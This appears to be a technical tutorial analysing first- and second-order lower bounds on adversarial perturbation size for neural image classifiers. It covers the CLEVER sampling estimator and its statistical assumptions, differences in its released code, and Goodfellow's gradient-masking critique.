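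The norm we use for the change determines the norm we use for the gradient. An ℓ2 change goes with the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, an ℓ∞ change with the ℓ1 norm, and an ℓ1 change with the ℓ∞ norm. To see why, suppose the gradient is (3, −1) and the change has size 0.1. In ℓ∞, the change can move both entries of the input by 0.1 in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. In ℓ1, the two entries share a total of 0.1, so the margin falls most, by 0.3, when the whole change is in the first entry. In ℓ2, the largest possible fall is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.316.

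We don't know s, but x₀ + sδ is certainly in the ball. Let L_j be the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q anywhere in the ball. This is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin, the fastest rate at which the margin can change within distance R of the input. Then

g_j(x₀ + δ) ≥ g_j(x₀) − L_j ‖δ‖_p.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is less than g_j(x₀)/L_j. The argument only covers changes of size up to R, because L_j says nothing about gradients outside the ball. Since the prediction changes as soon as any one rival catches up, the bound takes the smallest value over all rivals:

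Δmin ≥ min over j ≠ c of min( g_j(x₀)/L_j , R ).

For a targeted change, only the target class matters, so the outer minimum disappears.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved this bound with an integral in place of the mean value theorem. Weng and colleagues gave a shorter proof that starts from the Lipschitz constant. They picture the margin inside a double cone, between two lines of slope L_j and −L_j that cross at the input, and the bound is the distance at which the lower line reaches zero. Their proof doesn't mention Hölder's inequality, but it relies on an earlier result that equates the Lipschitz constant with the largest gradient norm. The version above, with the mean value theorem, appears in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). (Some of these papers state that the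 prediction is also safe at exactly the bound. The scores can tie there, so the guarantee strictly covers only smaller changes.)

For a linear classifier, the bound is exact if R is large enough, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In the line-image example of Fawzi and colleagues, the classifier adds up 25 pixels, and an image with an offset of 0.01 per pixel is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 above the threshold. The gradient consists of 25 ones, so its ℓ1 norm is 25 and its ℓ2 norm is 5. The bound is therefore 0.25/25 = 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 0.25/5 = 0.05 in ℓ2, which are the sizes of the uniform shift that reaches the boundary.

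### The choice of radius

The choice of R matters a great deal for the ellipse model, which isn't linear. Its margin is 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂², and the ℓ2 norm of the gradient is √(x₁²/4 + 4x₂²). Within a distance R of the origin, the norm is largest at (0, R), where it equals 2R. The margin at the origin is 1, so the bound is min(1/(2R), R), while the true Δmin is 1.

| R | Largest gradient norm, L | Margin divided by L | Lower bound |
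|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.707 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When R = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 because the proof covers only points within that radius. The bound is also 0.1 when R = 5, because the larger ball includes much steeper parts of the margin. Every row gives a valid lower bound, so we can try many radii and keep the largest bound. As R grows, L never decreases, so the ratio never increases, and the best radius is where the ratio equals R, which here is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

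Hein and Andriushchenko include this maximisation over R in their theorem and carry it out by binary search. Weng and colleagues instead use a large fixed radius, R = 5, in all their experiments. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.195, so the ball's radius was about 25 times that distance. In ℓ∞, images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart, so a ball of radius 5 around any image contains every possible image, as well as points that are not valid images.

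Hein and Andriushchenko point out that if inputs must be valid images, it is enough to maximise the gradient over the part of the ball within the permitted pixel range. The proof still works because the straight line between two permitted images contains only permitted images. Using the smaller region can lower L and so raise the bound.

### Where the bound loses ground

Even the best radius gives only 0.707 for the ellipse. The integral form of the proof shows where the rest goes. For any change δ that brings class j level with c, Hein and Andriushchenko first derive

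‖δ‖_p ≥ g_j(x₀) / (average of ‖∇g_j‖_q along the line from x₀ to x₀ + δ).

From the origin to (0, 1), the gradient norm of the ellipse model grows steadily from 0 to 2, so its average is 1 and the formula gives 1/1 = 1, the exact distance. But this inequality requires the endpoint, which is what an attacker is trying to find. Replacing the average along the line with the maximum over the whole ball removes that requirement, but in this example it causes the entire gap between the bound and the true distance. The bound uses the margin's fastest rate of decrease for the whole path, even though the ellipse's margin is flat at the origin.

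Working outwards in stages recovers some of the loss. Within 0.5 of the origin the gradient norm is at most 1, so the margin is still at least 0.5 at that distance. Between 0.5 and 1 the gradient norm is at most 2, so the margin can reach zero only after at least another 0.25. This raises the bound from 0.707 to 0.75, and with more and thinner rings it approaches 1. However, each ring requires a separate limit on the gradient.

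The maximum can also occur at a point irrelevant to the answer. With R = 5, the steepest points of the ellipse model are (0, 5) and (0, −5), deep inside the region where the model already predicts B. For a neural network, one steep spot anywhere in the ball lowers the bound, even if it lies in the opposite direction from the nearest boundary. Using Hölder's inequality can lower the bound further, because it treats the change as pointing in the most harmful direction at every step, which is impossible along a straight line if that direction keeps changing.

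### Networks with kinks

The derivation assumed a continuous gradient, which rules out most modern image classifiers. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Weng and colleagues extended the bound to ReLU networks by replacing the gradient with the one-sided directional derivative,

D⁺h(x; d) = limit of (h(x + td) − h(x))/t as t shrinks to 0 from above.

This is the slope of h at x in the direction d. It also exists at a kink, although it may differ between opposite directions. The new L is the largest absolute value of this slope over all points in the ball and all directions d of p-norm 1. Wherever the gradient exists, the steepest slope is its q-norm, so the old and new definitions agree.

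The proof follows the margin along a straight line segment. The segment crosses only finitely many of a ReLU network's linear regions, so the margin along it is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces. By the mean value theorem, the margin changes by at most L times the length of each piece. These lengths add up to the length of the segment, so the total change is at most L times that length, as before.

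Take the one-dimensional margin g(x) = 3 − max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), with the input at 0. The margin is flat to the left of 0, falls with slope 1 until x = 1, and falls with slope 3 after that. With R = 5, L is 3 and the bound is 3/3 = 1. The margin reaches zero at x = 5/3, so the bound is valid but loose, again because it uses the steepest slope for the whole distance.

The published proof has a sign error. It uses D⁺h(x; −d) as the left-hand derivative along the line, but the left-hand derivative is −D⁺h(x; −d). With the printed sign, even h(x) = x would have a kink at every point, because its directional derivative is 1 to the right and −1 to the left. The error doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the absolute values of these derivatives.

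The same argument covers other continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, such as max pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch. It fails for scores that jump, because no finite L works when a margin drops from 1 to −1 between points that are arbitrarily close together. This excludes decision trees, random forests, nearest-neighbour votes and networks that round their inputs. Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER concerns step-like functions of this kind.

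### Finding L for a neural network

The bound is certified only if the value used for L is at least as large as the true maximum. For the ellipse at R = 2, L is 4. Using 0.8 instead would give 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is above Δmin. CLEVER estimates L by sampling gradients in the ball, so its lower bound is also an estimate. Certifying the bound requires a proof that no point in the ball has a gradient steeper than the value used for L.

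Hein and Andriushchenko found a formula that bounds the norm of the margin's gradient for networks with one hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. The slope of a softplus unit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input grows. If a unit has weight vector u, its input within an ℓ2 ball of radius R can't differ from its value at x₀ by more than R‖u‖₂, so its slope must lie between two known values. The squared norm of the margin's gradient is a sum of terms, each containing the slopes of two units. Using the high values in the positive terms and the low values in the negative ones gives an upper bound on the sum. This bound is usually larger than the true maximum, because no single point in the ball would produce all those extreme values at once. Hein and Andriushchenko expected the computation to grow rapidly with more layers, since the method has to treat almost every path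 through the network separately.

A simpler alternative is a global Lipschitz constant, which bounds the gradient everywhere rather than in one ball, so one calculation works for every input. For a network with one hidden layer, this constant is at most the norm of the difference between the two classes' output weights times the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch a change. But a good classifier may be nearly flat over large regions and steep only in the narrow zones between classes, in which case the steep zones determine the constant used for every input. In the ellipse model, the gradient grows without limit, so the global constant is infinite and the bound is zero.

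Hein and Andriushchenko compared the guarantees from the global and local constants on networks with 1,024 hidden units. On average, the global guarantee was between 0.21 and 0.69 times the local one on MNIST, depending on how they trained the network, and between 0.13 and 0.24 times on CIFAR-10.

*Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2017), by Peck and colleagues, combines bounds across the layers of a deep network by working backwards from the output. It first computes a lower bound on how much the input to the last layer must change to alter the prediction, then on how much the input to the layer before must change to cause that, and so on back to the image. For instance, if a layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most 3, a change of size 6 in its output requires a change of at least 2 in its input. The method has rules for fully connected layers, convolutional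 layers with ReLU, and max pooling. Its running time per image is at most proportional to the number of the model's parameters and hyperparameters, so it is fast enough to use for choosing between models.

Peck and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no adversarial example smaller than the bound. The proof already rules these out, so the test mainly checks the calculation, and even a very loose bound would pass. A NIPS 2017 reviewer complained that the bounds were loose, since the smallest adversarial examples found in the paper were several orders of magnitude larger. The reviewer noted that the gap might be partly due to the attack, because the paper used the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, and suggested trying stronger ones such as DeepFool.

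A layer-by-layer bound tends to be loose because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one layer triples the first entry of its input and divides the second by 3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each can stretch a change in its input by a factor of 3, so the layerwise limit for the pair is 9. But the second layer undoes the first, so the pair doesn't stretch anything. Each extra layer multiplies the limit by another factor. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) found that lower bounds based on such layerwise factors were often close to zero for deep networks.

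That paper offers a tighter method, Fast-Lip, which computes a guaranteed upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. It also proves that, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can approximate Δmin to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every ReLU network, where n is the number of units. That factor is about 9 for 10,000 units. Any fast certified bound must therefore be far below Δmin on some networks, though these need not resemble the ones people train.

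*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) returned to the layerwise approach but made it local. Its method tracks which entries in each layer are zero and treats each linear step together with the ReLU that follows, so it can ignore stretching that the ReLU would cancel. The method runs on AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers, and the paper claims that its lower bounds on Δmin were the largest known for networks of that size.

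### Adding curvature

The first-order bound does not account for the possibility that the margin is nearly flat at the input. Weng and colleagues account for this with a second-order bound for twice-differentiable margins, including those of networks with smooth units such as tanh, sigmoid or softplus.

They expand the margin around the input, writing H for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. For some s between 0 and 1,

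g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀) · δ + ½ δᵀ H(x₀ + sδ) δ.

The bound then needs three numbers:

- γ = g(x₀), the margin at the input
- b = ‖∇g(x₀)‖_q, the size of the gradient at the input
- a, the largest value of ‖H(x)‖_{p,q} in the ball, where ‖H‖_{p,q} is the largest q-norm of Hv over all vectors v with p-norm 1.

In ℓ2, ‖H‖_{p,q} is simply the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value. Hölder's inequality limits the gradient term to b‖δ‖ and the Hessian term to ½a‖δ‖², so

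g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the bound for one rival class:

Δmin ≥ min( (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a , R ).

With several rivals, the bound is again the smallest result. If a is zero, the fraction is undefined, but its limit is γ/b, which is exact for a linear margin.

The theorem as printed defines b with the p-norm, while the proof uses the q-norm. The two are the same in ℓ2, so the paper's experiments, which all use ℓ2, aren't affected. In other norms the printed version can fail. For example, if the margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂ and changes from the origin are measured in ℓ∞, increasing both entries by 0.5 brings the margin to zero, so Δmin is 0.5. The gradient (−1, −1) has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so the proof's version correctly gives γ/b = 0.5. The printed version uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is 1, and gives a lower bound of 1, twice the true distance.

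For the ellipse at the origin, γ is 1 and b is 0 because the gradient vanishes there. The Hessian is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues −1/2 and −2, so a is 2. For any R of at least 1, the bound is √4/2 = 1, which equals Δmin. A larger R doesn't loosen the bound because the curvature doesn't grow. The bound is also exact in ℓ∞, where a is 2.5 and the result is √5/2.5 ≈ 0.894.

This is a favourable case. At the input (1, 0), the margin is 0.75, b is 0.5 and a is still 2, so the bound is about 0.651, while Δmin is about 0.816. The bound falls short because it assumes that the steepest slope and the strongest curvature lie in the same direction, whereas the gradient there points along x₁ and the strongest curvature is along x₂. It is still tighter than the first-order bound, which is at most about 0.586 at that input.

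Rapid small variations in the margin can make the second-order bound weaker than the first-order one. The margin 1 − x − 0.01·sin(100x) is almost a straight line, and from x = 0 the boundary is about 1 away. Its slope never exceeds 2, so the first-order bound with R = 1 is 0.5. But its second derivative reaches 100, so the second-order bound is only about 0.12. The second-order bound is also invalid for ReLU networks if one simply uses the Hessian wherever it exists. The Hessian is zero there, so the formula reduces to γ/b and doesn't account for the kinks. In the earlier one-dimensional ReLU example, the formula gives 2.5 at x = 0.5, but the boundary is only about 1.17 away.

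Weng and colleagues compared the two bounds on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10 with 72.6% accuracy. They estimated both L and a by sampling, so the results are estimated lower bounds. For each image they chose three target classes: the runner-up, a random class and the least likely one. All figures in the table except the percentages are ℓ2 distances.

| Target class | First-order average | Second-order average | Images with a larger second-order score | Average Carlini-Wagner distance |
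|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

The second-order score does best against the runner-up, as the formula would lead us to expect. When the margin γ is small, the curvature term has little effect and the bound is close to γ/b, which uses the gradient at the input instead of the worst one in the ball. For more distant targets, the curvature term matters more, and assuming the worst curvature all the way loosens the bound. If L and a are known exactly, both scores are lower bounds, so one could compute both and keep the larger. With sampled values, picking the larger score also favours whichever one sampling has overestimated.

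### Multiplying the logits

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant k doesn't change Δmin or either bound. The margin and its gradient both scale by k, so g_j(x₀)/L_j stays the same. In the second-order bound, γ, b and a also scale by k. The square root becomes √(k²b² + 2k²aγ), which is k times its old value, so k cancels from the fraction. Adding the same function to every logit has no effect either, since it cancels in the margin.

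Softmax probabilities don't have this property. In the ellipse model, the probability of A minus that of B is tanh(g/2), where g is the logit margin. With R = 1, the first-order bound calculated from these probabilities is about 0.46. If we multiply the logits by 10, it falls to about 0.10, because the probabilities now stay near 0 and 1 and change abruptly at the boundary. The bound calculated from the logits is 0.5 in both cases. Weng and colleagues therefore always compute CLEVER from the logits.

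## CLEVER: estimating the gradient bound by sampling

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) turns the first-order bound into a score by estimating the bound's one unknown, L, the largest gradient norm of the margin within radius R of the input. Proving an upper limit on L is hard for deep networks, so Weng and colleagues measure the gradient norm at random points and use a statistical model to extrapolate to the largest value. If the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high and may exceed Δmin.

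### The algorithm

The targeted version takes an input x₀, a rival class j and a norm p. With the settings from the original experiments, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of radius R = 5 around x₀.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin and take its q-norm, with q matched to p as before.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
4. Repeat these steps until there are 500 batch maxima.
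5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed values most probable. This distribution has a right endpoint, a value it can't exceed, and the endpoint serves as the estimate of L.
6. Divide the margin at x₀ by this estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

For example, a margin of 6 and an endpoint of 4 give a score of 1.5. If the endpoint is 1, the ratio is 6, but the score is capped at 5. The untargeted version runs the algorithm for every rival class and keeps the smallest score.

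One targeted score takes 512,000 gradients, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. That is about 512 times the 2,000 passes that AttackBench allowed an attack on one image. On a single graphics card, Weng and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds per batch for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, three ImageNet classifiers. At those speeds, the 500 batches for one targeted score take about 24, 42 and 74 minutes. An untargeted score for ResNet-50 would need a targeted score for each of the 999 rival classes, which would take about 29 days for one image. The page for the released code, *CLEVER* by huanzhang12, suggests using the runner-up class as a rough substitute, since it is usually one of the easiest to reach.

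Weng and colleagues tried 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches and found that 50 or 100 usually gave nearly the same score as larger numbers, though the score of one MNIST network with bounded ReLU units depended more on the number. They recommend starting with a small number and doubling it until the score settles. A settled score can still be wrong, because further batches drawn in the same way may keep missing the same steep region.

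A simpler method would skip the fit and use the largest gradient norm found. For a differentiable margin, no sampled norm can exceed L, so dividing the margin by the largest one gives a number at least as large as the true first-order lower bound. That number can be above or below Δmin. The fit is meant to estimate how far the true maximum lies above the samples. This estimate can be too high, which makes the score lower than it needs to be.

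### Extreme value theory in an exact case

The fit relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which describes the largest of N independent draws from the same distribution. As N grows, the distribution of this maximum may settle into a fixed form once we shift and rescale it by suitable amounts for each N. If it does, and the form isn't just a single point, it belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel and Fréchet families have no upper limit. The reverse Weibull family has one, and its distribution function is

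G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

Here a is the endpoint, b sets the scale and c sets the shape. In 1996, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang used the theory to estimate Lipschitz constants, but for functions of one variable and with slopes between pairs of points rather than gradients.

The margin g(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² in d dimensions allows an exact check. Take the origin as the input and ℓ2 as the norm. The gradient is −2x, so its norm is 2‖x‖, and the largest value in the ball is L = 2R. If we draw a point uniformly by volume, the chance that it lies within distance r of the origin is (r/R)^d, because volume grows with the d-th power of the radius. The chance that one gradient norm is at most y is therefore (y/2R)^d. For all N norms to be at most y, this has to happen N times, so the maximum has the distribution function

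(y/2R)^(dN).

To find the limit, we substitute y = 2R(1 − t/(dN)) with t ≥ 0. The function becomes (1 − t/(dN))^(dN), which tends to e^(−t). In terms of y, this is a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint a = 2R = L, scale b = 2R/(dN) and shape c = 1.

The extrapolation helps when there are few samples and few dimensions. For d = 2, N = 10 and R = 5, the average batch maximum is 10 × 20/21 ≈ 9.52, while L is 10. Fitting the distribution to many such maxima would recover most of the 0.48 difference. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and N = 1,024, the average maximum is only about 0.00001 below 10, so the fit can barely improve the estimate. Sampling works well here because the margin is steepest at the edge of the ball, where nearly all the volume is.

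### Does the theorem apply to networks?

The limit is reverse Weibull only if the chance of drawing a norm within s of the largest possible norm shrinks roughly like a power of s as s approaches 0. That power is the shape c. Weng and colleagues infer a reverse Weibull limit from the fact that the gradient norms in the ball are bounded, reasoning that the limit must then have a finite endpoint. But bounded norms can also have a Gumbel limit, which has no finite endpoint. Suppose the largest possible norm is 1 and the chance of drawing a norm within s of it is exp(1 − 1/s), which shrinks faster than any power of s. The limit is then Gumbel, because the rescaling in the theorem pushes the endpoint out to infinity. In this example, the largest norm in a batch of 1,024 is typically about 0.87, and the largest in all 512,000 samples is about 0.93. A reverse Weibull fit is not guaranteed to recover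 the true maximum of 1 from these samples.

A smooth peak in the gradient norm meets this condition but causes a practical problem. Near the peak, the norm falls with the square of the distance from it. The region where the norm is within s of its maximum therefore has a radius proportional to √s and a volume proportional to s^(d/2), so the shape parameter is d/2, or 392 for MNIST. Suppose the gradient norm is 2 at the input and falls to 1 at the edge of the ball, following 2 − (‖x‖/R)². A typical batch maximum is then about 1.02, and the largest of all 512,000 norms is about 1.03. The 500 maxima differ by only a few thousandths, yet the fit has to extrapolate from them to an endpoint almost a full unit higher. The maxima do follow a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint 2, but 500 values aren't enough to tell a shape of 392 from much smaller shapes whose endpoints lie close to the samples.

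ReLU networks violate the theorem's conditions outright. The gradient is constant within each linear region, so its norm takes only finitely many values. As N grows, a batch becomes certain to include the steepest region, and the maximum settles on a single value, which is the case the theorem excludes. Weng and colleagues prove the finiteness themselves for networks with one hidden layer. With U units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most the sum of the binomial coefficients C(U, i) for i from 0 to d. This gives 7 for three units and two inputs, but about 10³⁰⁸ for 1,024 units and 784 inputs. (The theorem describes the distribution function as piecewise linear, while the proof shows that it is piecewise constant.)

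With that many possible values, the sampled norms can look continuous, and a reverse Weibull curve may fit them well. The fit still can't reveal a region that no sample has hit. If the gradient norm is 10 in one ten-millionth of the ball and 1 everywhere else, 512,000 uniform samples have about a 95% chance of missing the steep region. The estimate of L is then 1, and the ratio is ten times too large.

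### The goodness-of-fit test

Weng and colleagues support the choice of distribution with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each image's batch maxima. The test measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the maxima follow the fitted distribution. They call a fit good if the p-value is above 0.05. Across eleven networks, three kinds of target class and two norms, the share of good fits was at least 98%, except for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, where it ranged from 93.3% to 98.2%.

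These percentages are weaker evidence of a good fit than they appear, because the standard p-value assumes that someone fixed the distribution before seeing the data. Fitting the distribution to the same 500 values used in the test makes the gap smaller and the p-value larger than they should be. The published results show a sign of this. Even if every set of maxima followed its reverse Weibull distribution perfectly, a correct test at the 5% level would reject about 25 of 500 images by chance. For a fully connected MNIST network, the test rejected none in any of the six combinations of target and norm.

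Passing the test is also weak evidence that the estimated endpoint is accurate. With 500 values, the usual 5% threshold is a gap of about 0.06, so a curve can be wrong by several percentage points and still pass. The endpoint lies beyond all the data, and two curves that agree closely over the observed range can end at very different values. A pass means that the curve describes the sampled maxima reasonably well, but CLEVER depends on the curve being right about gradients that the samples didn't include.

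### Where the samples fall

How well the samples cover the ball is a bigger concern than which distribution fits them. In d dimensions, the inner ball of radius R/2 holds 2^(−d) of the volume. The table shows the effect on uniform sampling with R = 5.

| Dataset | Input dimensions | Share of volume within 2.5 of the input | Typical distance of the closest of 512,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | about 10⁻²³⁶ | 4.91 |
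| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10⁻⁹²⁵ | 4.98 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 10⁻⁴⁵³¹³ | 4.9996 |

All of the sampled points lie near the surface of the ball. But on the four MNIST networks that Weng and colleagues tested, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the prediction at average ℓ2 distances between 1.1 and 1.5. Uniform sampling therefore misses the gradients that determine whether the prediction changes at those distances.

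An example in 784 dimensions, with a margin that depends only on the distance r from the input, shows how large the error can be. The margin is 1 up to r = 1, falls with slope 10 to −1 at r = 1.2, and then falls with slope 0.02r. The boundary is at r = 1.1, so Δmin is 1.1. The true L is 10, and the first-order bound with R = 5 is 0.1, which is valid though loose. The ball of radius 1.2 that contains the steep shell holds about 10⁻⁴⁸⁶ of the sampled volume, so every sampled gradient norm comes from outside it. The batch maxima follow the same distribution as in the exact case, on a smaller scale, with an endpoint of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The fit is excellent, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, and the cap reduces the score to 5, more than four times Δmin. Neither the goodness-of-fit test nor extra batches would reveal the error.

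The ℓ∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 10, while valid pixel values span a range of length 1, so a uniformly drawn point has a 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ chance of being a valid MNIST image. If we move each invalid pixel to the nearest permitted value, about 90% of the pixels become pure black or pure white, and the gradients come from images that are mostly noise.

### What the released code does

Weng and Zhang's (2017) sampler for the paper, *estimate_gradient_norm.py*, differs from the published description. According to its comments, the points for ℓ2 sampling start with a norm of about 1. The script multiplies each by a random factor drawn uniformly between 0 and 3, so their distances from the input are spread roughly evenly over that range, whereas the published description would put most of them near 5. The script then clips every pixel to the permitted range, which shortens some distances. For an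 all-black image, roughly half of the changes would darken a pixel, and clipping cancels these, leaving about 71% of the distance.

This covers small distances far better than uniform sampling. Before clipping, about a third of the points lie within a distance of 1 from the input. In the example with the steep shell, about 34,000 of the 512,000 points land in the shell, so the samples include the slope of 10 and the score falls from 5 to 0.1. The statistical argument requires only independent draws from one distribution that reaches the steepest parts of the ball, so the sampling need not be uniform. But the code computes a different measure from the one described in the paper. The algorithm that Nicolae and colleagues give for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox follows the paper and samples uniformly.

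Spreading out the distances doesn't make the samples more likely to lie in the right direction. In 784 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10⁴⁸ lies within 60° of any given direction. If the margin is steep only in a cone around the path to the nearest boundary, random points will almost certainly miss the cone at every distance. An attack is more likely to find that path because it follows the gradient.

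The script also measures the gradient's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms at the same points, and the companion script converts them into scores for all three perturbation norms. At least two of the three scores therefore come from points that were not sampled for that norm. The sampler also computes and prints the gradient norm at the input, but the ordinary score doesn't use it. Since L can't be smaller than this norm, dividing the margin by it would give an upper limit on the score with almost no extra computation.

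The companion script, *clever.py*, also by Weng and Zhang (2017), does the fitting. According to its comments, the standard optimiser sometimes diverged or settled on bad parameters, so the script tries seven starting values for the shape, from 0.1 to 100, and keeps the fit with the highest Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value. This also makes the test easier to pass, because the script reports the best of seven attempts. By default, the script adds a penalty of 0.01c² to the quantity it minimises, to keep the shape from growing without limit. For the smooth peak with its shape of 392, the penalty would be about 1,537, so the fit would settle on a much smaller shape and an endpoint far below 2.

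If the best p-value is below 0.001, Weng and Zhang use the largest sampled norm instead, which can make the score too high but never too low when the margin is differentiable. The script also omits the cap at R, so a margin of 6 and an estimated L of 1 give a score of 6, even though gradients were sampled only within a distance of 3.

Another implementation, in the current Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, draws its batches from a pool of random samples whose size is the batch size multiplied by a setting called pool_factor. With a factor of 10 and batches of 1,024, the pool holds 10,240 points. If 500 batches draw from it, each point is used about 50 times on average, and the batch maxima contain far less information than if they came from 512,000 separate gradients. A published CLEVER score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sampling distribution, the radius and the version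 of the code.

### Later estimators

Weng and colleagues kept extreme value theory when they extended CLEVER to the second-order bound later in 2018. The new score samples the curvature of the margin, so it requires the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at each point. The released code finds this by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until the estimate stops changing, for at most 500 rounds. If the strongest curvature is upward, the code then searches for the strongest downward curvature, since only downward curvature can bring the margin below its straight-line prediction. Stopping early can only underestimate the strength of the curvature, so the score can come out too high for this reason as well as because the samples miss steep or curved regions.

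Sampling can also be combined with a proven upper limit on L, such as the one from Fast-Lip or the layer-by-layer method of 2021. If both cover the same ball, L lies between the largest sampled gradient norm and the proven limit. Suppose the margin is 4, the largest sampled norm is 8 and the proven limit is 10. The true first-order bound is then between 0.4 and 0.5, and a better estimate of L could hardly improve it. If the proven limit were 800, the true bound could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5, and we couldn't tell whether the samples had missed a steep region or the proven limit was far too high. Searching for larger gradients from the steepest sampled points could raise the lower limit on L, but like an attack, the search can stop at a local maximum.

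## Masked gradients: the objection to CLEVER and the reply

CLEVER gives too high a score when its random samples miss the steepest parts of the margin. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that adding a single rounding step can cause this in almost any network. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER shares the main flaw of attacks, since uninformative gradients can make a vulnerable network look robust by either measure. Weng and colleagues replied later that year with a way to compute CLEVER for networks that round their inputs.

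### A staircase in front of the network

Let g be the margin of a network with no defences, and let h round every entry of the input up to the next multiple of 1/c:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

The margin of the modified network is f(x) = g(h(x)). The function h is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of f is zero everywhere except at the jumps. The jumps take up no volume, so a random point almost surely misses them and every sampled gradient norm is zero. This makes the estimate of L zero and the ratio of the margin to that estimate infinite. The cap then reduces every image's score to R, which is 5 in the published setting.

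The staircase doesn't necessarily make the network harder to fool. Goodfellow suggests c = 255, which matches the brightness levels of an 8-bit image, so h leaves such images unchanged. The networks with and without h therefore give every 8-bit image the same label, and any adversarial example in that format works on both.

In the ellipse model, a staircase with c = 10 reduces Δmin at the origin from 1 to 0.9, because any x₂ just above 0.9 now rounds up to 1 and changes the prediction. Yet with R = 5 the first-order score rises from about 0.1 to 5.

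### How narrow the ramps have to be

CLEVER's theory doesn't cover margins that jump, so Goodfellow also replaces each jump with a short linear ramp, which makes the function continuous and the theory applicable. The margin is very steep on the ramps, so the true L is large and the true first-order bound is small. But as the ramps get narrower, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one falls towards zero.

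This is correct in the limit, but for images the ramps must be very narrow. Let φ be the fraction of each step that the ramp fills. Goodfellow's drawing has φ = 1/5, so a single number has an 80% chance of being on a flat part. For an image, the gradient is certain to be zero only if *every* pixel is on a flat part. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the chance of that is 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁷⁶. A typical sample would have about 157 pixels on ramps.

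Ramps of this width would lower the ℓ2 score. Each ramp climbs a whole step in a fifth of the distance, so it multiplies that pixel's gradient by five. If all pixels contribute equally to the original gradient, the new one is five times as large at a fifth of the pixels and zero at the rest, and its ℓ2 norm is √5 ≈ 2.24 times the original. The score falls to about 45% of its former value. This clearly shows the effect of the ramps on the sampled gradients, although the score still exceeds the true first-order bound because L can be up to five times its original value when all the pixels are on ramps together.

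The ramps are completely hidden only if every pixel of every sample misses them. CLEVER's 512,000 samples contain about 4 × 10⁸ pixel values. In a ball of radius 5, a typical pixel moves by about 0.18, or 45 steps, so its position within a step is close to random.

| Fraction φ of each step | Expected pixel values on ramps | Chance that none is on a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 80 million | practically zero |
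| 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 2% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 37% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 | 96% |

So φ has to be well below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for MNIST and well below 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 entries. A single hit usually spoils the effect. The slope of a ramp is 1/φ, so one sampled gradient would be enormous, the fitted endpoint would be at least as large, and the score would drop to nearly zero.

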